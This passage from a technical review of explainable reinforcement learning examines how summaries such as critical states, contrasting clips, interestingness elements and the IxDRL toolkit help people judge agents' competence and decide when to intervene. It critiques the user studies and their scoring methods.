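Huang and colleagues argue that critical states prepare a user for supervision. Before the robot starts work, the user looks at what it does in the states it treats as critical. The user can reject the robot if it takes a wrong action, treats a harmless situation as critical, or leaves out an obvious danger. If the user approves it, every state that comes up later fits one of these descriptions:

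- **The user doesn't think the choice matters.** There is no reason to intervene.
- **The choice matters, and the user has seen the robot treat such a state as critical.** The user has already approved its action and can leave it alone.
- **The choice matters, but the robot doesn't treat such a state as critical.** The user should take control immediately.

For example, a self-driving car's critical states may include red lights and pedestrians on crosswalks, but not pedestrians crossing elsewhere. A passenger who noticed this would take the wheel when someone stepped into the road away from a crosswalk.

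In the first test of this argument, Huang and colleagues used the game Pong and put together sets of critical states by hand, without a trained agent. They divided 72 online workers among six groups. One group saw a correct set, and four saw sets with one error each. The error was a missing danger, a wrong action, or a harmless state presented as critical (a clear case for one group and a borderline case for another). The sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. They then said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which were critical.

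People who saw a wrong action gave significantly worse ratings on all three questions than people who saw the correct set. Neither a missing danger nor a false alarm significantly lowered the ratings. People who saw these errors tended to take control more often in the critical situations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Even among people who saw the correct set, almost half took control in a critical situation much like one they had watched the robot handle well. They did so somewhat less often than people who had read only the 95% figure.

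In the main study, Huang and colleagues trained two deep-network policies to steer a car past slower traffic, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Their overall crash rates were close, at one per 700 steps for the better policy and one per 640 for the worse, but the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty online workers each judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states per policy, another saw random states, and a third watched a one-minute recording.

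The group that saw critical states tended to trust the better policy more, but the difference was not significant. Participants also rated how likely they were to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical. The group that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups showed no such difference.

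People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy. Leaving a policy in control is safe only if it would not have crashed. Huang and colleagues compared answers between the two policies but did not score each answer against what the policy would have done next. The study therefore shows that people could tell the two policies apart, but it gives weaker evidence that they would intervene at the right moments.

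### Clips that compare two agents

When two agents are both fairly good, separate summaries may hide the difference between them, because both may treat the same moments as important and act correctly in them. Amitai and Amir tested this with three Frogger agents trained by standard Q-learning, without deep networks. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the others averaged about half that. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips often failed to pick the better agent. In one clip, some viewers thought the best agent was indecisive because it hopped back and forth between logs.

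Their alternative, called DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. Where their choices differ, the program lets the second agent act for a few steps, then returns it to the point where they split. It scores each split by the difference in value between the two end states, using the sum of both agents' estimates, and shows the highest-scoring splits with both agents on screen. In a test with 74 people, viewers of these clips identified the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. In a second test, 45 people judged which of two deep networks driving on a highway showed a trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance. The new clips were significantly better for one of the two pairs of agents.

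This method suits agents that choose from a short list of actions. A robot that sets its speed and direction on a continuous scale will almost never choose exactly the same numbers as another robot, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, instead search for whole scenarios in which two robots behave very differently. They place the robots in identical copies of a simulation, and a search program controls the surroundings, making the same changes in both copies. At each step the program earns the squared difference between the robots' actions:

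d = Σ (action of robot 1 − action of robot 2)²

The sum runs over the numbers that make up an action. A good clip must show different outcomes as well as different actions, since two robots can swerve in opposite directions and then swerve back to the same place. When either robot reaches its goal, the program also receives a reward for the squared difference between the robots' final states. It tries many sequences of changes, concentrates on the promising ones and keeps those with the highest total rewards.

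Du and colleagues tested this on three deep networks that steered a robot through a simulated crowd. The networks were snapshots from one training process, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. Forty online workers took part, and the baseline clips came from randomly chosen scenarios.

| Task | Contrasting clips | Random scenarios | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 95% (114 of 120) | 54% (65 of 120) | 50% |
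| Put three robots in order | 65% (26 of 40) | 30% (12 of 40) | 17% |

The improvement is very large, but it is based on only six contrasting clips. The search selects for differences between the robots, regardless of which does better. In these clips the better robot evidently looked better, but another search might find an unusual scenario where the weaker robot does better, and that clip would mislead viewers.

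### Dangers the agent has not learned

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both depend on the agent's own estimates, so they show users only the dangers the agent has learned to recognize. Suppose a driving agent never encountered ice in training. On an icy bend it values all four of its actions at 10, although braking hard is really worth −100. Both value-based scores are zero, so neither summary will include the bend. With correct values, the maximum minus the minimum would be 110, and the bend would probably top the list.

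Better estimates would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the car steers so badly on ice that it will crash whichever action it takes next. All four actions are then correctly worth −100, so the gap between them is again zero, even though a supervisor would want to know about this bend more than any other. These scores measure how much the next action matters, not how well the agent will do.

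A summary made from recordings of an agent also can't show places the agent never visited, which is why the critical states in the study by Frost and colleagues never showed the room where the test would start. A well-trained agent that always starts in the same room may take almost the same route every time, and no method of choosing among those recordings can show what it would do elsewhere.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such scores match the reward that mistakes actually lose. They used deep networks that played the video games Pong and Beamrider, and tested no users. At chosen moments they replaced the agent's next actions with random ones, up to 32 in a row, and repeated this many times to find the average loss of reward. The score was the same as in HIGHLIGHTS for agents trained with the APE-X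 algorithm, and the gap between the highest and lowest log probabilities of the actions for those trained with A3C.

The scores were only weakly and noisily related to the real losses. One Pong agent won by nearly the maximum margin, yet its network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations. In 100 games of Beamrider, the score just before the agent's destruction was among its highest 5% in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. If the scores were unrelated to danger, this would happen in about 5% of cases, so they are informative. But a supervisor who looked only at the top 5% of moments would have missed more than half of A3C's losses and more than three-quarters of APE-X's.

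Grushin and colleagues also convert the scores into a safety margin, which a supervisor might find easier to use. The margin is the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss passes a chosen limit, with about 95% confidence. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, with a limit of one unit of reward, the margin averaged 9.2 actions over a whole game and 2.5 just before the agent was destroyed. They leave testing whether this helps people to future work.

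Amir and Amir accept that a weak agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. They suggest combining importance estimates from several agents, which could help if at least one of them has learned that a state is dangerous.

Huang and colleagues reply that if the robot never treats a dangerous situation as critical, that is itself a warning. A user who knows the task should notice the omission and either refuse to use the robot or take control when that situation arises. They also suspect that a policy whose critical states make no sense will fail outside its training conditions, even if it performs very well within them, though they call this a hunch.

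It is hard for people to notice what is absent from ten pictures. The icy bend might be missing because the car doesn't recognise the danger, because a picture of some other bend represents its group, or because the recording contained no ice. The user can't tell which, and should take control only if the car can't handle ice. In the Pong study, where the sets were tiny and the game was simple, a missing danger barely affected people's trust. The reply also doesn't help with dangers that neither the user nor the agent has thought of.

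Huang and colleagues admit that their approach demands a lot of mental effort from users and assumes that they know the task. To address this, they propose working out how users generalise from the examples, then showing them further states, critical or not, that correct the users' mistakes. *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, adds examples from outside the robot's training conditions.

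## Showing weaknesses as well as strengths

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states select the moments where the choice of action matters most, so viewers may see little of an agent's routine play or its ordinary failures. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) compared eleven ways of choosing clips and tested whether each gave people an accurate idea of where an agent does well and where it struggles. They checked viewers' answers against the agents' results in 2,000 games, which makes this the most direct test of whether behaviour summaries convey competence.

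The study provides only limited evidence about deep agents and their supervisors. Its agents used Q-learning over just four discrete features, not deep networks, and its viewers didn't know they were judging machines. The instructions called the agents "players" so that viewers would take them for humans.

### Choosing the moments

The study uses the term "interestingness elements" for the moments worth showing. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed a preliminary version of these elements in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*. The user study tested seven elements, all computed from records of the agent's play: how often it visited each state, which actions it took there, which state came next, and its estimated values.

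The simplest elements are the states that the agent visited most and least often. Common states show its typical behaviour. Rare states are harder to interpret, because the agent may have had little practice there, it may have learned to stay away after a disaster, or the state may be remote and irrelevant to the task. The 2020 system worked only with table-based agents, and *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) redefines the elements for deep reinforcement learning agents.

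Two more elements depend on how consistently the agent acts in a state. The program computes the entropy of its choices and divides it by the largest possible value:

evenness(s) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Here p(a) is the share of visits to s in which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. Evenness lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a less certain choice. For example, it is 0.5 if an agent with four actions took two of them equally often and never used the others. The records include training games, so a state can count as uncertain because the agent was slow to learn what to do there, even if it now always does the same thing.

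The next two elements use the agent's value estimates, V. A state s is a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every next state s′ that the agent has observed, and a local maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for all of them. For example, a state worth 40 is a local minimum if the agent has only ever moved from it to states worth 55 and 60. A minimum is not necessarily a mistake. In Frogger, the best agent's minima included the starting position, where the player returns after either dying or scoring.

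The last element is a longer stretch of play from a local minimum to a local maximum, which should show how the agent gets out of a difficult position. The program finds the most likely route from the minimum to each maximum. It then multiplies each route's likelihood by the value of the state where the route ends, and picks the route with the highest product. For example, a route with a 90% chance of reaching a state worth 3,000 would beat one with a 50% chance of reaching a state worth 5,000, because 2,700 is more than 2,500.

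### Three agents with different faults

In Frogger, the player moves a frog from the bottom of the screen across a busy road, a strip of grass and a river, where the frog has to jump between floating logs to reach a lilypad. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, after which the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, the frog falls into the river or drifts off the screen on a log, or the player uses up 100 moves without completing the level.

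The agents did not receive the whole screen. Each of their four features gave the nearest thing in one direction: a car, a log, water, a lilypad, the edge of the game, or nothing. Reaching a lilypad earned 5,000 points of reward, and a death normally cost 200. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents for 2,000 games each:

- The optimised agent could detect cars at a moderate distance, which the researchers had tuned for good results.
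- The high-vision agent could detect cars from more than twice as far away. This made it so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves.
- The fear-water agent had the same vision as the optimised agent but lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice the reward for a lilypad. Its initial values also gave it less reason to explore. It learned to stay on the bank, so it never reached a lilypad.

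The researchers then recorded another 2,000 games for each agent.

| | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Lives lost per game | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Some of the computed measures already separated the agents. The optimised agent had 33 states where its choice of action was certain, the high-vision agent had 10 and the fear-water agent had 2. The average error in predicting values would have been a misleading sign of skill. It was 270 for the optimised agent and only 30 for the fear-water agent, probably because so little happened to an agent that avoided both the river and the lilypads.

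### What viewers saw and how the study scored them

Most clips lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds, centred on the chosen moment. The video faded in and out around each clip, and the researchers removed the level, points, lives and remaining moves from the screen. Six summary types each contained four clips of one kind: favourable moments (maxima), unfavourable moments (minima), certain choices, uncertain choices, common states or rare states. Three types paired opposite kinds, with two clips of each. One type contained one clip of each of the six kinds, and the last was a single sequence of up to 80 steps.

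The study had 82 online participants, but the researchers excluded five who had failed a quiz about the game or finished too quickly, leaving 77. Each person saw six of the eleven summary types, with videos of all three agents side by side. The researchers told them that the players changed each time, although the three agents were always the same. Between 36 and 50 people judged each summary type.

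| Question about each player | Possible answers | Record used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it spend more time? | River, middle grass, road, bottom grass | Share of game time in each region |
| Where does it need more practice? | The same regions, or none | Deaths in each region, without lives lost by running out of moves |
| Can it reach advanced levels? | Agreement from 1 to 5 | Average level reached |
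| Does it need help to get better? | Agreement from 1 to 5 | Average lives lost per game |

Viewers also rated their confidence in their answers.

For the two questions about regions, the researchers converted the answers and the record into shares that add up to 1. They compared the two sets of shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They used the same method to check whether viewers understood how the three agents compared with each other. For ratings of a single agent, they used the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1.

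### Which clips gave an accurate picture

The table gives the divergence for the comparison between agents. Lower is better.

| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavourable moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain choices | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain choices | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Common states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
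| Favourable and unfavourable | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Common and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One long sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Showing common and rare states together worked well, with a divergence of 0.06 on both questions, although each kind did badly on one question when shown alone. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a summary with only good or only bad moments can mislead people, and that showing both gives a more accurate view.

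Clips of certain choices are an exception. They are as one-sided as clips of favourable moments, yet their scores of 0.09 and 0.02 are about as good as those of the common and rare pair. But people who saw only certain choices misjudged where the high-vision agent needed practice, with a divergence of 0.63, compared with 0.04 for the pair. An operator deciding when to step in needs to know where the agent is weak, so the pair would probably be more useful.

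The case against one-sided summaries is clearest when the optimised and high-vision agents are scored separately.

| Question and agent | Favourable only | Unfavourable only | Both | Common and rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs practice: optimised | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Needs practice: high-vision | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Advanced levels: optimised | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
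| Advanced levels: high-vision | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Needs help: optimised | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Needs help: high-vision | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

On all three questions, favourable clips gave a more accurate picture of the strong agent, and unfavourable clips a more accurate one of the weaker agent. This is a problem for anyone who doesn't yet know how strong their agent is, because favourable clips would make a weak agent look better than it is and unfavourable clips would make a strong agent look worse.

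The high-vision agent shows how this happens. Its favourable moments, such as sitting on a log in front of a lilypad, were much like those of the optimised agent. Its rare states also tended to be on the river, near the left edge of the screen. But it spent most of its time on the road, where it wasted its moves. People who saw only favourable or only rare moments badly misjudged where it spent its time (0.70 and 0.77) and probably never saw its main weakness.

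Mixing favourable and unfavourable clips didn't always help. For the optimised agent's need for practice, the mixture scored 0.47, worse than either kind of clip alone.

The summary with one clip of each kind scored only 0.52 on advanced levels and left viewers least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people, and that the rare and uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were. They describe its results as poor overall, which is slightly too harsh, because its average divergence on where the three agents spent their time was 0.17, the second lowest of all eleven types.

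Viewers were most confident after watching the single sequence. Their confidence was significantly higher than after one clip of each kind, but the overall effect of summary type was not significant (p = 0.047, where the study required p < 0.01). The sequence could last 80 steps, so it wasn't much shorter than most other summaries, which had four clips of 21 steps each, or 84 steps in total.

The study gives no margins of error for the divergences, so small differences such as 0.06 against 0.09 mean little. Its significance tests show that the choice of clips changed people's answers, but not that one summary type was more accurate than another. No group saw random clips or a table of results, so the study can't show that choosing clips by these elements is better than choosing them at random.

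### When a correct answer counts as wrong

The river is the fear-water agent's main weakness. It can cross the road, but it won't jump onto the logs, which it must do to score. Sequeira and Gervasio note that viewers thought this agent needed practice everywhere, when it had the most difficulty at the river.

Their scoring gives the opposite answer because it measures the need for practice by deaths in each region, and an agent that never enters the river can't die there. A viewer who correctly ticked only the river would have disagreed completely with the record, while one who ticked only the road, where cars killed the agent 3,604 times, would have scored well. Because the agent never entered the river, it also ran out of moves and lost 2,396 lives, which the scoring doesn't count.

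All eleven summary types scored badly on this question for the fear-water agent, with divergences from 0.44 to 0.80. These figures don't show whether viewers missed the weakness or noticed it and lost marks for saying so, so the lowest divergence, 0.44 for common and rare states, isn't evidence for that pair. The pair still leads on this question without the fear-water agent, because its divergences for the other two agents were 0.01 and 0.04, and no other summary type scored below 0.15 for both.

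Death counts are a poor measure of weakness for the other agents too, because they depend on how often an agent visits each area. The optimised agent died in the river almost six times as often as the high-vision agent, but it also crossed the river far more often. To reach an average level of 4.6, it had to bring at least seven frogs across in a typical game, while the high-vision agent needed only two. Leaving out lives lost by running out of moves also excludes 70% of the high-vision agent's losses.

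A better measure would be the share of attempts that succeed in each region. For the river, researchers could count how often a frog that reaches the bank then reaches a lilypad. The fear-water agent would score zero, and viewers who ticked the river would be right.

### A distance that answers could hardly change

The scores for the fear-water agent's overall ability have a different fault. The distance between the answers and the record was 0.99 for all eleven summary types when participants judged whether the agent could reach advanced levels. When they judged whether it needed help, the distance was 0.99 for ten types and 0.98 for the other. These figures seem to show that everyone was completely wrong about this agent, whichever type of summary they had watched.

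They follow almost entirely from the formula. Sequeira and Gervasio rescaled the ratings and the game results to run from 0 to 1, then treated each as a bell curve with a mean m and a standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance* (2020) gives the squared distance between two such curves:

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

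The fear-water agent reached level 1 in every game, so the spread of its results, σ₂, is zero. This makes the square root zero and the distance 1, however close the two means are. The reported 0.99 presumably comes from using a tiny number in place of zero. The same problem affects lives lost, because the agent lost exactly three in every game.

Suppose that viewers' average answer is exactly right and that their answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is one step on the five-point scale. The distance then depends only on how much the agent's results vary:

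| Spread of the agent's results | Distance, although the average answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The fear-water agent's distance would have been lower only if viewers had agreed almost perfectly. A third of the distances in this part of the study are for this agent, and they give practically no information about whether people understood it.

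The same fault affects the other agents to a lesser degree. The spread of the answers shows how much viewers disagreed, while the spread of the results shows how much an agent's games differed, and there is no reason why the two should match. The level reached by the high-vision agent varied little from game to game, so the formula may also explain part of its large distances on that question.

Sequeira and Gervasio think the scores were poor because the fear-water agent's behaviour was so limited that no kind of clip revealed anything distinctive. A separate test partly supports this explanation, since the choice of clips affected ratings of this agent much less (effect size 0.07) than ratings of the other two (0.32 to 0.40). But this shows only that ratings of the agent hardly varied with the choice of clips, and those ratings may have been correct.

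Their main conclusion is that no summary type works for every agent in every situation. The evidence for this is weaker without the faulty scores, but some remains. Summaries showing both common and rare states did well for both remaining agents on the need for practice and fairly well on the need for help. On advanced levels, no summary type brought the distance for the high-vision agent below 0.48, though the formula may partly explain this.

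### What a divergence of 0.06 means

The comparison between agents avoids the problem of zero spread, but its scores are easy to misread. Sequeira and Gervasio turned the average ratings of the three agents into shares with a Boltzmann distribution:

share of agent i = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(xⱼ/τ)

Here xᵢ is the average rating of agent i, the sum runs over all three agents, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Adding the same amount to every rating leaves the shares unchanged. If viewers rate the agents 4, 3 and 2 when they should have rated them 3, 2 and 1, the divergence is still zero. So a low divergence means people saw the differences between the agents, but they may still have overrated all three.

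The question about practice, where viewers could tick no region, has a similar problem. Each region gets a share of one quarter if every viewer ticks nothing or if every viewer ticks every region, so the score is the same for an agent that seems to need no practice and one that seems to need practice everywhere.

The temperature also matters, and the study doesn't report it. Suppose two agents have average ratings of 4.1 and 4.0. Their shares would be 52 to 48 with a temperature of 1, but 88 to 12 with a temperature of 0.05, so a trivial difference in ratings would become a large difference in shares. The temperature must have been below 1 for the question about advanced levels, because the study reports a divergence of 0.92 for rare states, and with a temperature of 1 even the most extreme ratings possible would give only about 0.82.

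With a low temperature, the agent with the highest rating gets nearly all the share. The question about advanced levels then mostly tests whether viewers could identify the best agent, and the question about help mostly tests whether they could identify the worst. This would explain why common states scored 0.00 on one question and 0.73 on the other. Viewers probably recognised the optimised agent as the best but thought the high-vision agent needed a little more help than the fear-water agent. The good scores for common and rare states together may mean only that viewers correctly identified the best and worst of three very different agents.

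### Labels, numbers and unexpected goals

Viewers did not know how the researchers had chosen the clips. The instructions called them highlights and asked people to judge how well each player could play in general. Someone who saw four unfavourable moments could reasonably have taken them as typical, not knowing that the program had looked for such moments.

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding a short description of what the clips show, along with figures for the agent's overall performance. Both ideas seem sensible, though the study didn't test either. A label such as "the agent's four worst moments in 2,000 games" would warn people not to generalise from the clips, and a success rate would show how often such moments occur. If labels and numbers correct most of the errors, the choice of clips may matter less than these results suggest.

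Viewers may have made more errors because they believed they were watching humans. A person who avoids the river in one clip might try it in the next, and a person who can jump onto one log can usually jump onto another, but viewers can't safely assume either about a trained agent. Sequeira and Gervasio see the deception as an advantage because it makes the results independent of how the players learned. But an operator knows that the agent is a machine and may interpret the same clips differently.

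Another element, contradictory goals, exposes the fear-water agent's weakness without any clips. It compares the agent's local maxima with the states its designer regards as goals, which in Frogger are those where the frog faces a lilypad. All the maxima of the optimised and high-vision agents met this condition, but none of the fear-water agent's three maxima did. Its highest-valued state had water in front of the frog and a car behind it. A supervisor could understand a plain statement that none of the situations this agent values most is next to a lilypad. However, someone has to list the goals in advance, and the researchers left this element out of the user study.

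## Measuring competence inside a deep network

Sequeira and Gervasio's measures for their Frogger agents relied on a table of states, which a deep network doesn't have. Their 2023 toolkit, IxDRL, instead runs a trained network many times and turns its outputs into scores meant to show where the agent is competent and where a person should step in.

### From a trained network to a display

The toolkit works in four steps:

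1. Run the trained agent many times from varied starting conditions and save each run.
2. At every step, record the observation, action and reward, along with whatever the network outputs, such as a state value or the probability of each action.
3. Turn these records into scores. Each dimension gets one score per time step, on a scale from −1 to 1.
4. Analyse the scores by averaging them into a profile of the agent, sorting the runs into groups, or looking for features of the situation that go with high or low scores.

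A graphical display plays videos of the runs, sorts them by their average score on a chosen dimension, and plots the results. There are seven dimensions, and the algorithm that trained the agent determines which are available.

| Dimension | What it should show | What the algorithm must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How good the agent's situation is | State values |
| Goal conduciveness | Whether the situation is getting better or worse | State values |
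| Incongruity | Events that don't match the agent's estimates | State values and rewards |
| Confidence | How strongly the agent prefers one action | Action probabilities (policy-gradient methods) |
| Riskiness | How much a wrong action would matter | Action values or action probabilities |
| Stochasticity | How much the outcome depends on chance | A distribution of values (distributional methods) |
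| Familiarity | How much experience the agent has of the situation | Several models that predict the next state (model-based methods) |

The scores use no information from later in a run, so a program could in principle compute them while the agent works and alert an operator. (The value score also needs the highest and lowest values from all the runs, so a live version would have to borrow that range from earlier tests.)

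### Scores from the value estimates

The value score rescales the state value so that the lowest value in all the recorded runs becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

value score = 2 × (V(s) − lowest V) / (highest V − lowest V) − 1

A high score should mean that the agent is near its goal. But the scale is relative to each agent's own estimates, so a poor agent's highest estimate scores 1, just as a good agent's does. A single outlier can also distort the scale. If values normally lie between 0 and 10 but reach 100 once, every normal value scores −0.8 or lower.

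Goal conduciveness measures how fast the value is rising or falling:

goal conduciveness = sin(arctan(100 × change in V per step))

Here V runs from 0 to 1, and the toolkit estimates the change from the last three values. The sine and arctangent keep the score between −1 and 1. If the value rises by 0.1% of its range in one step, the score is 0.10. A 1% rise gives 0.71, and a 5% rise gives 0.98. An operator could read a sharp drop as a sign that something has just gone wrong.

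Incongruity compares what happened with what the agent had estimated:

incongruity = (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) / range of rewards

Here s is the previous state, s′ is the current one, and r is the reward received between them. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent leaves a state worth 10, gets no reward and reaches a state worth 6. The difference is 0 + 5.4 − 10 = −4.6. If rewards in this task span 10 points, the score is −0.46, meaning the outcome was worse than estimated. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using such moments to alert an operator. However, incongruity stays near zero during a failure that the agent's estimates already took into account.

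### Scores from the action probabilities

The confidence score uses J, the evenness measure from the Frogger study (entropy divided by its largest possible value), but applies it to the policy's current probabilities instead of a count of past actions:

confidence = 1 − 2J

An agent that always takes the same action scores 1, and one that gives all its actions equal probability scores −1. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the toolkit uses a different measure of spread.

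Riskiness has two versions. For agents that estimate action values, it is the gap between the best and worst action, as in HIGHLIGHTS. For agents that only have action probabilities, the toolkit uses the most probable action and the runner-up:

riskiness = 2 × (highest probability − second-highest probability) − 1

The table shows both scores for an agent with four actions.

| Action probabilities | Confidence | Riskiness |
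|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.2 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.12 | −0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | −0.58 | −0.98 |

The agent in the top row clearly favours one action, yet its confidence score is below zero. Its entropy is 0.94, which is 68% of the maximum of 1.39, so J is 0.68 and the score is 1 − 1.36 = −0.36. The three unlikely actions contribute 0.69 of the entropy, because entropy includes every action the policy might still take. The score is zero when entropy is half its maximum. If the other three actions are equally likely, this happens when the favoured action has a probability of about 81%.

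The agent in the third row, which is about equally likely to take either of two actions, gets a higher confidence score than the agent that chooses the same action 70% of the time. An operator would probably misread a negative score as a sign that the agent doesn't know what to do.

Sequeira and Gervasio hope that riskiness will identify situations where one action is far less probable than all the others, so that an operator can forbid it. The formula for probabilities can't do this because it leaves out the least probable action. The bottom row could be the drone beside the power line, with three safe directions and one that the policy has learned never to take. The riskiness there is −0.98, almost the lowest possible.

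### Scores for chance and inexperience

Stochasticity should show how much the result of an action depends on chance. The toolkit measures how spread out the agent's estimated returns are with an index, D, from the sociologist Robert Leik:

D = 2 / (K − 1) × Σ min(c, 1 − c)

K is the number of possible values, and the sum runs over these values, with c the probability of getting that value or a lower one. D is 0 if one value is certain, and 1 if half the probability lies on the lowest value and half on the highest. The score is the average over all actions of

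1 − 4 × |D − 0.5|

A certain result scores −1, and an even spread over 51 values scores 0.96, which makes sense. But the riskiest action in the task, with an equal chance of the best and the worst result, has a D of 1, so it scores −1, the same as a certain result.

Measuring familiarity requires several models that each predict the next state, trained on different samples of the agent's experience. Their predictions should be similar where the models had plenty of data and differ where they had little.

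familiarity = 1 − (2 / K²) × Σ d(prediction i, prediction j)

K is now the number of models, d is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1, and the sum counts each pair of models twice. With four models whose predictions are all 0.2 apart, the sum is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 and the familiarity is 0.7.

A low score could warn a supervisor that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. A high score is harder to use, because an agent can have a lot of experience with a task and still do it badly. If a robot has fallen at the same step thousands of times in training, its models will agree that it will fall there again, so the score will be high.

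### Three agents, 1,000 runs each

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the toolkit on three tasks. In Breakout, a video game, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In Hopper, the agent is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In the third task, a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. It can first capture other buildings to gain tanks or aircraft called Banshees. Banshees fly over obstacles, and the command centre's defenders can't shoot them down.

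| | Breakout | Hopper | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Distributional Q-learning | Model-based, with soft actor-critic | VTrace, an actor-critic method |
| Result | Reward of 110 ± 143 | Reward of 3,415 ± 105 | Objective reached in 36% of runs, defeat in 25%, out of time in 39% |
| Dimensions available | All except familiarity | All seven | All except stochasticity and familiarity |
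| Separate scores | 6 | 10 | 13 |

The toolkit can produce more than seven scores because it also computes confidence for each of Hopper's joints, and confidence and riskiness for each type of StarCraft unit. The researchers deliberately did not train the best possible agents, so that there would be weaknesses to find.

They first averaged each score over all steps and runs. Hopper's average value score was above 0.5, while the other two agents' averages were below zero. Incongruity and goal conduciveness averaged about zero for all three agents. These near-zero averages reveal little about the agents, because rises and falls cancel out. In StarCraft, incongruity was high when the agent gained Banshees or the enemy received reinforcements, but these events were too rare to affect the average.

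### Sorting runs into groups

The toolkit can also group similar runs using only these scores, without information about points or lives. In Breakout, a run ended whenever the agent lost a life. The toolkit averaged each score over a run, then merged the runs with the most similar averages. Fourteen groups scored best on a standard measure of fit, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose five to keep the number and size of the groups manageable.

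| Runs | Lives left | Reward | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 | 3.5 | 12 | 248 | Early in the game, little progress |
| 226 | 3.7 | 318 | 2,879 | Early in the game, good progress |
| 70 | 1.0 | 359 | 740 | The ball got above the wall and destroyed it from there |
| 190 | 0.3 | 29 | 332 | Late in the game, few bricks left |
| 63 | 2.0 | 37 | 166 | Few bricks left, ball lost on the right |

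The overall average reward of 110 describes hardly any of these runs. The 296 runs in the two best groups averaged 328, and the other 704 averaged 19. The toolkit found this split without seeing the rewards, so its scores do carry some information about performance. (A simple chart of the rewards would have shown the split too.)

The test was easier than it looks. All 70 runs in the third group had exactly the same reward, length and number of lives, and the 63 runs in the last group also matched one another on all three measures. Each of these groups is probably one run that the simulator repeated, and almost any method would put identical runs together.

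The groups also don't give a supervisor a way to tell in advance how well a run will go, which is what they most need to know. The first two groups both come from early in the game, but one earned 12 points per run and the other 318, and the grouping doesn't identify any condition that would predict which kind of run is about to start. The late runs with few bricks left had the lowest value scores, but this may not mean the agent is weak there, since even a perfect player has little reward left to collect then.

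Groups from StarCraft come closer to usable conditions. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) described seven of them in the toolkit's precursor, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which covered five of the seven dimensions. They compared whole sequences of scores, using a method that lines up similar passages in runs of different lengths. Marines and Marauders are the two types of infantry the agent may start with.

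| What happened | Value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders attacked and failed or died | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders gained tanks, then wandered around | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines attacked an exposed command centre, or died attacking another building | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marines gained tanks, then died in another attack while the tanks wandered | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Marines gained Banshees, which destroyed the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 |
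| Much the same, but all the Marines died (3 runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Marines captured both other buildings and gained tanks, then wandered | −0.65 | −0.25 |

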